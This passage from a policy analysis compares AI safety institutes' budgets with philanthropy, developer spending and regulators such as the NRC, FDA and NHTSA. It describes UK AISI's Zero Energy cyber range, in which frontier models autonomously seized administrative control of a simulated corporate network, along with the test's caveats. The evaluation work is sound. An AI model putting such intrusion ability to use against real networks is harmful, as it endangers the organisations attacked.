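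The ratios also move for reasons unrelated to safety. If the price of chips halved, every institute would look twice as well funded. If Amazon built a data centre to serve more customers with the same models, the institutes would look worse funded, although testers would have no more models to examine. One year's capital spending also buys equipment that lasts for several years. Spread over five years, $730 billion becomes $146 billion a year, and UK AISI's share rises from 0.011% to 0.055%.

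A testing body's workload depends mainly on how many models need testing, how many dangers it tests for, and how much each test costs, none of which grows in proportion to computing.

The ratios are good evidence that if an institute is too small, the reason is not that the industry can't afford to fund it. A levy of 0.01% on the four companies' capital spending would raise $73 million, nearly enough to pay for UK AISI, and the companies would hardly notice it.

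Developers' spending also affects what an institute pays for staff and computing, because it buys both in the same markets. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to some 5,300 people, and it took in more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Such a company can outbid a government for almost any engineer. A flat £60 million budget therefore buys less expertise each year even if general inflation is low, which is a better argument for an increase than the raw ratio of the institute's budget to developers' spending.

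### What a serious test costs

The best argument that testing needs more money is that tests are getting more expensive. The GPT-6.2 Astra run cost little, but that price leaves out the work of building the test. A test loses most of its value once a model can pass it, so UK AISI now needs a harder one.

Long tasks raise the cost of building a test. To claim that a model can do a job that takes a skilled person a week, testers need to know how long the job takes, and they usually find out by paying people to do it. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, five specialists attempt each one, and they charge $100 an hour. The human comparison costs $25,000 if each task takes an hour and $1 million if each takes 40 hours.

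Running the model is a further cost. The Astra run cost about $9.40 an hour ($50 over 5 hours and 18 minutes). At that rate, a 40-hour attempt costs $377, and ten attempts at each of 50 tasks cost about $190,000. Ten attempts are reasonable because a model may fail a task nine times and succeed once, and an attacker needs only one success. Testing ten models a year this way would cost $1.9 million, or $2.9 million with the human comparison. The larger total is under 4% of UK AISI's planned budget but 29% of the US center's appropriation.

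These assumptions are illustrative and could be wrong in either direction. Models often work faster than people, which would cut the token bill, but hundreds of agents working together would raise it steeply. The sum also omits the salaries of the staff who design the tasks, the simulated computer networks used for cyber tests, and the effort needed to draw out a model's full ability so that a low score reflects real weakness. A rough guide to how such costs divide is the Mercor AI Safety Fund, a $5 million grant programme from a company that supplies experts to AI developers, which pays for researchers' hours, model usage and specialists' time, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grant-making platform Manifund.

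The same bulletin describes AI Forge, a programme for related research that two American public research funders run with the US center. It offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and control. The center's whole appropriation would pay for six such projects and leave $1 million for everything else. Rising test costs already limit what the US center can attempt, and they are a reason to watch Britain's budget.

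### What philanthropists give

Private donors spend much more on AI safety than the institutes do. The largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money and, since 2026, some of Moskovitz's. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to the field.

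The first two columns of figures below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. The last column is a lower estimate that counts mainly money the funders have announced, recorded or already moved.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Lower estimate, 2026 | What the expected figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | $492m | All catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI |
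| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $130m | Biological and cyber defence, and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | $177m | Mostly other donors' money, which it directs |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $30m | Also animal welfare and democracy |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | $60m | A target for money raised from many donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | $64m | Mostly AI, with some other causes |
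| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | $45m | A first joint grant round by several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | $25m | Estimates, since the fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | $53m | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | $1,076m | |

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the gap between the two 2026 totals. Its public database shows $286.9 million of relevant grants so far in 2026. The sum rises to $492 million with a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, $10 million for a mathematician's new institute and one year of a two-year, $70 million grant to Redwood Research. The rest of the billion may go to AI safety later in the year, or to biosecurity and other risks. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than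 $130 million in grants but had not published a list of recipients by November.

Longview's $177 million figure comes from an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (July 2026). The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. The hiring page that gave the $200 million target is no longer online.

Double counting has little effect on the totals. BlueDot, which runs courses and makes small grants, has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient, so as much as $11 million of BlueDot's giving may be Coefficient's money. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing and has been replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. These overlaps could total about $16 million. If Coefficient's billion dollars also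 included the $34 million that Moskovitz is giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, the overlap would be about $50 million, or under 3% of the higher total.

Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals would cause a larger error, because it would count some grants twice. The research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are already in the table.

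On these figures, UK AISI's $80 million equals between 4% and 8% of private giving in 2026, and the US center's $10 million equals at most 1%. However, much of the private money pays for things an institute doesn't do, such as career grants, training courses and policy advocacy. Philanthropists must spend much less than $1 billion on testing frontier models, but funders don't report that spending separately. Roughly half of all private funding depends on one household's fortune, so two people could, by changing their minds, withdraw more money than all the governments in the institutes' network provide for testing.

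### What developers spend on safety

None of the developers' accounts in these comparisons list safety spending separately. Epoch AI sorts company spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, and for Anthropic it cannot separate out staff. Safety spending would also be hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count the whole cost as either safety or product development.

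The clearest published sums are small contributions to shared funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. It distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, announced no new recipients in 2026, and seems to be winding the fund down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, but Manifund found no published amount for any of them.

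AI developers' internal spending on safety is surely much larger. If only 1% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to safety research and testing, that would be $400 million a year at the third-quarter rate, five times UK AISI's planned budget. The 1% is an assumption, chosen to show that even a small share would exceed that budget.

Safety budgets also leave out the cost of delay. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had postponed training a powerful model over security concerns. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a postponement cost it 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose $13 million, more than the US center receives in a year. An institute's finding that leads to a delay can therefore impose costs well above the institute's own budget, and those costs have to be subtracted when estimating the institute's value.

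### Whether public money adds to private money

If a government pays for something that a foundation would have funded, total spending rises by less than the government spends. Economists call this crowding out. If a government spends *G* and a share *d* of it replaces private money, the net addition is *G* × (1 − *d*). For example, if UK AISI gave £10 million a year in outside research grants and half of that replaced private grants, the grants would add £5 million a year. The £5 million lost to crowding out would be 8% of the institute's planned budget.

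However, a foundation that no longer needs to support one laboratory can support the next project on its list. How much that matters depends on whether good projects are waiting. Many small projects are. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed under Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the programme funded 33. Large organisations seem to be scarcer than the money to fund them. In September Coefficient called for founders to start new AI safety groups and offered the most successful of them $20 million to more than $200 million. Public grants to small projects would probably free private money for other deserving ones, while a large public grant to an established group might leave a foundation struggling to find another use for its money.

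Public money can also attract private money. The Alignment Project, for instance, combines money from UK AISI, foundations and companies. Some partners might have given nothing to alignment research without a government body to select the projects. Others, such as Schmidt Sciences, already had their own AI safety programmes and may only have moved money from those programmes into the Alignment Project. Nobody can tell how much of the project's £27 million is new without knowing what each partner would otherwise have done.

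People are scarcer than money. If an institute hires a tester from a nonprofit, total spending rises but the number of testers doesn't. Philanthropy helps with this shortage. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and some of them may later work for a government.

Private gifts could in turn give a finance ministry an excuse to cut an institute's budget. On 13 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than half of UK AISI's planned budget, though the institute is not the only recipient. The Treasury still promised the institute an extra £120 million that month. This is a single case, from a month when ministers were anxious about AI, so it is weak evidence of what a government would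 do when money is short.

### What only a state can buy

Private funders cannot do some of an institute's work, however much they spend. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are secret and which are already in textbooks. Governments can clear their own staff to see the secret details. A foundation can pay for a good test of published chemistry, but it cannot give its grantees a security clearance or show them intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to build.

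UK AISI can also put its findings before the Prime Minister, as it did after the Astra test. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was twice the institute's planned budget for a year, but no grant, however large, entitles its recipient to the same standing with ministers.

Early access to models is a weaker case. Developers voluntarily give it to both public and private testers. A government institute can also lose it, as UK AISI did in September.

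Governments can also commit money for longer. Britain has published its institute's budget to 2029/30, whereas private plans change quickly. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The American institute lacks this advantage while it is funded by stopgap laws.

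Private funders can offer a freedom to publish that a state may lack, but that freedom depends on where their money comes from. Astralis refuses donations from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Coefficient gives away its shares in the for-profit AI companies it backs to keep its policy grants free of financial interest, while the OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value. The Trump administration stopped the US center from publishing, but it had no such power over a nonprofit that tested the same models with private money.

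## Comparing the budgets with those of other safety regulators

Nearly all the government bodies that oversee reactors, medicines, aircraft, cars and banks have bigger budgets than an AI safety institute, and most have legal powers that the institutes lack. Their total budgets overstate what they spend on judging whether a technology is safe, though, because they also cover largely unrelated work such as air traffic control and grants to state police.

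### Eight bodies and what they cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors and nuclear materials. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC has $971.5 million and 2,802 staff in fiscal 2026, and the administration wants to cut these to $892.3 million and 2,606 in 2027. The 2026 budget comes to about $347,000 per staff member, including contracts and travel. At that rate, the US center's $10 million would pay for 29 people, and UK AISI's planned £60 million for about 230.

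The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has $22.6 billion and 44,846 staff, mainly because it runs the country's air traffic control. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* puts safety oversight and certification at $1.80 billion, or 8% of the total. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has $1.41 billion, but its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* allocates about $1.0 billion of that to grants, mostly to states. The account that pays for vehicle standards and recalls has $200 million, plus $129 million that Congress moved into it from temporary infrastructure money.

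The Food and Drug Administration has a budget of $7.07 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Its human drugs programme accounts for $2.50 billion of that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sits in the Commerce Department like the US center, licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that Congress gave it $235 million for 2026, a rise of 25%. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. The bureau has requested $450 million for 2027. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* says the request includes 1,077 additional posts, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's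 *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 as the number the bureau is seeking. That figure is almost certainly the total, because the new posts that both list add up to only 385.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In its *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026), it requests $145 million to employ 445 people and another $42 million in one-time funding. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. The British figures below are rounded and slightly older.

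| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Who pays | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | $22.6bn, of which $1.80bn for safety oversight | 44,846 | Mostly taxes on air travel | Certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, and can ground them |
| FDA | $7.07bn | Over 18,000 before layoffs in 2025 | About half industry, half taxpayers | Approves drugs and devices, inspects factories |
| NHTSA | $1.41bn, of which $200m for vehicle safety | 590 | Fuel taxes and general taxation | Sets vehicle standards, orders recalls |
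| FCA | About £780m | About 5,000 | Levies on financial firms | Authorises and fines firms |
| NRC | $971.5m | 2,802 | 84% from fees on licensees | Licenses, inspects, penalises |
| BIS | $235m | 585 funded posts in 2024 | Taxpayers | Licenses exports, investigates, penalises |
| NTSB | $145m, plus $42m one-time (2027 request) | 445 | Taxpayers | Investigates and recommends |
| ONR | Roughly £100m | About 700 | Mostly charges on nuclear sites | Licenses, inspects, prosecutes |

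### When industry can be made to pay

Fees cover 73% of the FDA's human drugs programme but about 1% of its food programme, mostly because the law requires FDA approval for new drugs but not for most foods. Drug companies therefore gain from paying for a quick review. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, with conditions to ensure that they added to tax money rather than replacing it. It has to renew them every five years, after the FDA has negotiated the terms with the industry, and critics see those negotiations as a way for companies to influence their regulator.

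An AI safety institute is closer to the food side, because a developer that doesn't need its approval could refuse testing if charged for it. If reviews were mandatory, as the AI Security Act proposes, the government could charge for each one.

The NRC's rates suggest what such a charge might look like. It proposed billing $336 an hour in 2026, with a reduced rate of $154 for developers of advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). If ten people spent four 40-hour weeks on one AI model, the full rate would come to about $538,000. Ten such reviews a year would bring in $5.4 million, more than half of the US center's appropriation. The hourly rate rose by 5.7%, mainly because the NRC had fewer staff doing direct work. A small body that relied on fees would risk similar increases, because its fixed costs would be spread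 over few billable hours.

Even the NRC doesn't bill industry for everything. Congress excludes some work from the fees, including preparing rules for advanced reactors, for which the agency had $19.4 million in 2026. Few such reactors are far enough along for the NRC to bill anyone, and the rules will benefit whoever builds one. Alignment research and tests of open-weight models also benefit many parties and are hard to bill to any one of them, so taxpayers would probably have to fund that work even if developers paid for pre-release tests.

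### How the ranking changes with the denominator

UK AISI and the US center have smaller budgets than all eight other bodies, even when those bodies' budgets exclude air traffic control and road safety grants. The ranking changes when each budget is divided by total government spending or by the revenue of the industry the body watches.

The table assumes federal spending of $7.4 trillion and British public spending of £1.4 trillion. The industry figures are also round numbers: $31 billion for nuclear electricity (780 terawatt-hours at $40 a megawatt-hour), $250 billion for American airlines, $500 billion for prescription drugs after discounts and $770 billion for new vehicles. For AI, the table uses Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, $68 billion, because that figure is disclosed. No single industry's revenue would be a fair base for BIS, the NTSB or the two British regulators.

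| Body or programme | Budget | Share of its government's spending | Share of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human drugs | $2,498m | 0.034% | 0.50% |
| FAA safety oversight | $1,800m | 0.024% | 0.72% |
| FCA | $1,040m | 0.056% | n/a |
| NRC | $971m | 0.013% | 3.1% |
| BIS | $235m | 0.0032% | n/a |
| NHTSA vehicle safety | $200m | 0.0027% | 0.026% |
| NTSB | $145m | 0.0020% | n/a |
| ONR | $133m | 0.0071% | n/a |
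| UK AISI | $80m | 0.0043% | 0.12% |
| US center | $10m | 0.00014% | 0.015% |

As a share of government spending, UK AISI's budget rises from ninth place to sixth, ahead of the American export control bureau, vehicle safety programme and accident investigators. Relative to industry revenue, it is also larger than the budget for NHTSA's vehicle safety work, and would remain so until AI developers' combined revenue passed about $300 billion a year. The US center is last on every measure. The NRC has the largest budget relative to industry revenue because there are few reactors and they sell a cheap product, so its rank doesn't show whether it is overfunded.

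The middle column includes spending funded by fees. If we count only taxpayers' money, the FCA's budget falls to zero and the NRC's falls to $152.6 million, or 0.0021% of federal spending, which is half of UK AISI's share.

### The $850 million claim

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claims that the US center would get $850 million a year if it received the same share of the government budget as its British counterpart. The think tank does not show its calculation. The obvious method, dividing the UK institute's £60 million by Britain's £1.4 trillion budget and multiplying by the US budget of $7.4 trillion, gives about $317 million. Using £66 million gives $349 million, and using the £100 million a year that UK AISI may get after the October Budget gives $529 million. By this method, Britain would need to spend about £160 million a year on the institute for the claim to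 hold.

Other pairs of totals give other answers:

| British total | American total | Equivalent US budget |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending, £1.4tn | All federal spending, $7.4tn | $317m |
| All public spending, £1.4tn | Federal, state and local spending, about $11tn | $471m |
| Departmental budgets, about £670bn | Spending Congress sets each year, about $1.9tn | $170m |
| Day-to-day departmental budgets, about £520bn | All federal spending, $7.4tn | $854m |

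The last row almost exactly matches the think tank's figure. This may be a coincidence, but the think tank could easily have made the mistake of comparing that row's two totals, which cover different things. The British total leaves out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, while the American total includes them. The second row is the fairest of the four in one respect, since British public spending includes schools and other services that American states and cities pay for.

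A defensible figure lies between $170 million and $530 million, far above the center's $10 million but well below $850 million. Even a figure in that range would be a strange target, because the work of testing models doesn't grow with a country's population or pension spending.

### Licensing, inspecting and enforcing

Safety regulators cost more than AI safety institutes partly because they do more. The NRC devotes $411.6 million and 1,380 staff to operating reactors, and much of that pays for inspectors and for engineers who review licence changes. An institute that mostly tests models by agreement with developers has no such duty. The FAA asked Congress for $9.1 million to add 46 posts for certifying drones and other new kinds of aircraft, which is nearly as much as the US center's whole appropriation.

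Enforcement can also cost more than the rest of a regulator's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's defence-related budget for 2024 included $54.7 million for enforcement and $35.1 million for administering export controls, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The bureau wanted to raise enforcement spending to about $158 million in 2026. If a legislature gave an AI institute the power to compel tests and punish developers who refused, the institute would need investigators and lawyers, and soon a much larger budget.

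A large budget doesn't guarantee good oversight either. The FAA told Congress that an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, had found 14 areas in which the agency had not properly implemented international standards. The FAA admitted this in a request for more money, so it had a reason to be frank.

### The closest relative

The NTSB is not a close match for an AI safety institute, although both can only make recommendations. The NTSB starts work after a crash, with a legal right to the wreckage and records, while an institute looks for dangers beforehand and depends on the developer for access. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit, which investigates AI incidents, resembles the NTSB more than UK AISI does.

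NHTSA's crash tests are a closer comparison. The agency buys cars from dealers, as any customer could, and runs them into barriers. UK AISI does much the same when it downloads an open-weight model to test. The comparison doesn't hold for unreleased models, which no tester can buy.

The closest match to an AI safety institute is probably the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC says the office provides independent expertise for regulatory judgments, tries to anticipate significant safety problems and supports technical standards. Like an AI institute, it deals mostly with events that have rarely or never happened, so it has to rely more on experiments and models than on accident counts. It also advises decision-makers and doesn't license anything itself. Unlike an AI institute, however, it is part of an agency that issues licenses, and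 reactor operators have to supply that agency with data.

If that is right, the institutes should be compared with the research and testing arms of regulators, and their budgets look much less unusual in that comparison.

| Unit or programme | Budget, 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA research, engineering and development | $290m |
| NHTSA vehicle safety research | $107m, including $70m of temporary infrastructure money |
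| UK AISI | $80m |
| FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research | $72m |
| NRC's preparation for advanced reactors | $19m |
| US center | $10m |

Britain's institute falls in the middle of the range. The American institute's budget is about half of what the NRC can spend on rules for advanced reactors alone. Research arms are easy to cut. The administration's 2027 request, for example, would reduce the FAA's research budget from $290 million to $165 million. A government that wanted to treat AI testing as ordinary safety research would therefore have to protect it from similar cuts.

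### What regulators know about their own value

NHTSA has the best evidence, because car crashes are so frequent. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, estimated the effect of each safety technology separately. For seat belts, for example, researchers compared belted and unbelted occupants of the same car in the same crash. For changes to the car itself, they compared death rates in models built just before and just after the change. Kahane then used the number of deaths in a given year to calculate how many more people would have died in the same crashes without the technologies. In 2004 he estimated that they had saved 20,851 lives in 2002. His 2015 update estimated 27,621 lives saved in 2012 and about 613,500 from 1960 to 2012.

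A companion study estimated that the equipment added $11.35 billion to the cost of the vehicles sold in 2002. Dividing that by the 20,851 lives saved gives about $544,000 per life, well below the $3 million that the Transportation Department then used as the value of a statistical life.

Kahane's estimate doesn't measure the return on NHTSA's budget, because car buyers paid the $11.35 billion and the agency itself spent very little by comparison. Kahane also counted technologies that manufacturers had installed before any rule required them, so some of those lives would have been saved without NHTSA. Anyone assessing an AI institute faces the same problem whenever a developer fixes a weakness that the developer's own staff might have found a week later.

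The NRC works in the other direction, by deciding in advance what a safety improvement is worth. It measures radiation exposure in person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem (a unit of dose) received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten. The value of avoiding one person-rem is

risk of death per person-rem × value of a statistical life = 0.00058 × $9.0 million ≈ $5,200.

The NRC adopted a value of $2,000 per person-rem of avoided radiation dose in 1995 and raised it to $5,200 in 2022. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, which is an expected dose of 20 person-rem a year. A new valve that halved the chance would avoid 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000, or $1.04 million over 20 years before discounting. On these figures, the NRC could justify requiring a valve that cost $800,000 but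 not one that cost $2 million.

Fines are a worse measure of a regulator's value. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new export enforcement agents would pay for themselves through penalties, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The request was for nearly $152 million. But fines only move money from companies to the Treasury. The benefit of export controls is that they keep chips from hostile armies, and agents who did this by deterring every smuggler would collect no fines.

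### What AI lacks

Kahane's method needs many accidents. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if a new technology halved the deaths, the change would be obvious within days. But if AI caused one disaster every ten years and an institute halved the rate, an analyst would need about 230 years of data before the change and another 230 after it to tell the effect from luck with the usual 95% confidence. The first period would contain about 23 disasters and the second about 12.

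Reactor accidents are rare too, but the NRC can still quantify the risk. Its engineers combine estimates of how often pumps fail, how often backup power doesn't start, and how often operators make a particular mistake. Those rates come from thousands of reactor-years of operation. The link from dose to death comes from studies of people exposed to radiation, above all the survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan.

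An AI version would need estimates of how often people attempt an attack with a model's help, how often the safeguards stop them, how often the attack then works against a real target, and how much harm follows. Evaluations provide some of this data, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack, but there is no comparable record for the other steps. These rates are also harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump, because a pump design may be used for decades, while developers replace their models within months and attackers change their methods as they learn.

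## Tracing how an institute could reduce a loss

Without a long record of accidents to count, anyone judging an AI safety institute has to follow the steps by which a test might prevent harm. Money spent on an institute makes people safer only if five things happen:

1. **Access.** The institute gets the model, early enough for a test to matter.
2. **Discovery.** Its staff find a real problem.
3. **Action.** Someone with the authority to respond does so.
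4. **Effect.** The response makes the harm rarer or smaller.
5. **Addition.** None of this would have happened without the institute.

Suppose UK AISI receives an unreleased model, and its testers find a prompt that gets the model to help attack a hospital's network. They tell the developer, which strengthens the safeguards before release, and the new safeguards stop a criminal who would have used the same prompt. If the developer's own testers were about to find the gap, the institute saved them a few days but did not prevent the attack, because the developer would have fixed the gap anyway.

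As a formula,

expected loss avoided = *p* × *L* × access × discovery × action × effect × addition,

where *p* × *L* is the expected loss without the institute. Effect is the share of the loss that the response removes. The other four terms are probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. A zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, and better testing is worth more where people act on the results.

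Three groups can act on an institute's finding. Developers can change the model, ministers can use whatever powers they have, and organisations such as banks can defend their own networks, which may help even if the developer ignores the warning.

### Getting the model

UK AISI's access depends on the consent of the developers and their government, and it lost that access for 17 days in September 2026. Unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security (relayed in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

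The request covered models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. When UK AISI regained access in October, customers had been using the models for more than two weeks, so it was too late for testing to lead to repairs before release. Kelly also reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, so the White House may not be the cause of every gap in access.

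Access can also be partial. A developer might share a model two days before launch, or share only the version with its safeguards on. A version without safeguards is more informative because it shows what an attacker could do after getting round them. The AI Security Institute says its agreements also give it a privileged view of how companies develop their models, which lets it support their safety decisions.

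The US center also relies on voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, then removed the details from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements may still be in force, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as before.

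### Finding a real problem

Testers can miss a dangerous ability or report one that would matter little outside the laboratory. The best evidence that UK AISI finds real weaknesses comes from the companies it tests. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes its tests and risks. In their 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, respectively, OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, according to Transformer. A company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, although it may like customers to know that a government body has examined it.

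Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual accounts of the institute's parent department, give a larger total of dozens of vulnerabilities found in tests before release. The count is hard to interpret because thirty ways of making a chatbot break minor rules matter less than one way of getting a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

Outsiders can examine the institute's published capability tests more closely. Zero Energy, the test that the Astra models solved in late 2026, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The builders did not deliberately include a way in. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research department's machines.

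*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the widely reported run of 5 hours and 18 minutes was much faster than usual. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The institute published a long list of caveats. No human defenders were watching the network, and staff had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, which worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking in from outside.

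All of that made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. But no human helped the models, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. UK AISI therefore called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a less reliable guide to how often they would succeed against a network with people defending it.

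AISI has also published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across the models it has tested since November 2023. Its study of how AI persuades people appeared in *Science*, where referees from outside the government would have checked it.

The US center's best-documented findings concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without needing permission. It reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In July 2026, the center and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

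None of the vulnerabilities in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable came from the US center. It may have found nothing, found the same vulnerabilities as UK AISI, or passed its results privately to other agencies. Developers also choose what goes into a system card, so an omission is only weak evidence that the center's tests are poor. Transformer describes the center's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

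### Who acts on UK AISI's findings

Companies that publish a tester's finding have at least read it, and they have a commercial reason to fix the problems they admit to. Larger decisions are harder to trace to UK AISI. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the version the institute tested, and required extra security checks for wider access. OpenAI did not say that the test had prompted these measures, and it already put safeguards of this kind into its public models. No developer in these cases publicly delayed or withdrew a model because of what UK AISI had found.

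The link to defenders is much clearer. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published advice based on them. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to patch weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect systems they could not patch or monitor. He also used the institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier to predict that models as capable as Astra would be freely available during 2027.

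UK AISI also has the Prime Minister's attention. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham quoted its directors' letter to a committee of MPs and said he would use Britain's year leading the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester compact", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This is the clearest political act connected with the institute, but the letter may not have prompted it. Burnham had asked for the letter himself, and de Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November. His office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the 28th, The Straits Times reported.

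The letter therefore probably gave him authority and wording for a concern he already had. The institute may have helped create that concern, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. There is little public evidence of this because such advice is private. The compact is still only a plan, and Donald Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails.

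### How the US center lost influence

The center played a small part in the two most important American AI decisions of 2026. Its tests apparently had little influence on the export controls on Anthropic's models, although its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what Mythos could do. According to Transformer, the center was equally peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

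Several changes had already weakened the center. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Trump's executive order of 2 June then gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of building classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, pointed out that the same agencies would decide which models the process covered. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The center's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

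A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Politico's sources later linked Cairncross's office to the request to withhold models from UK AISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the center was to continue testing internally, and some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

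The halt was partial. The center has since published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the latest assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports about American models and some politically sensitive subjects.

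Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. Khanna's letter calls this a resignation in one place and elsewhere cites reports that the White House had forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the center, which still had no permanent director in November.

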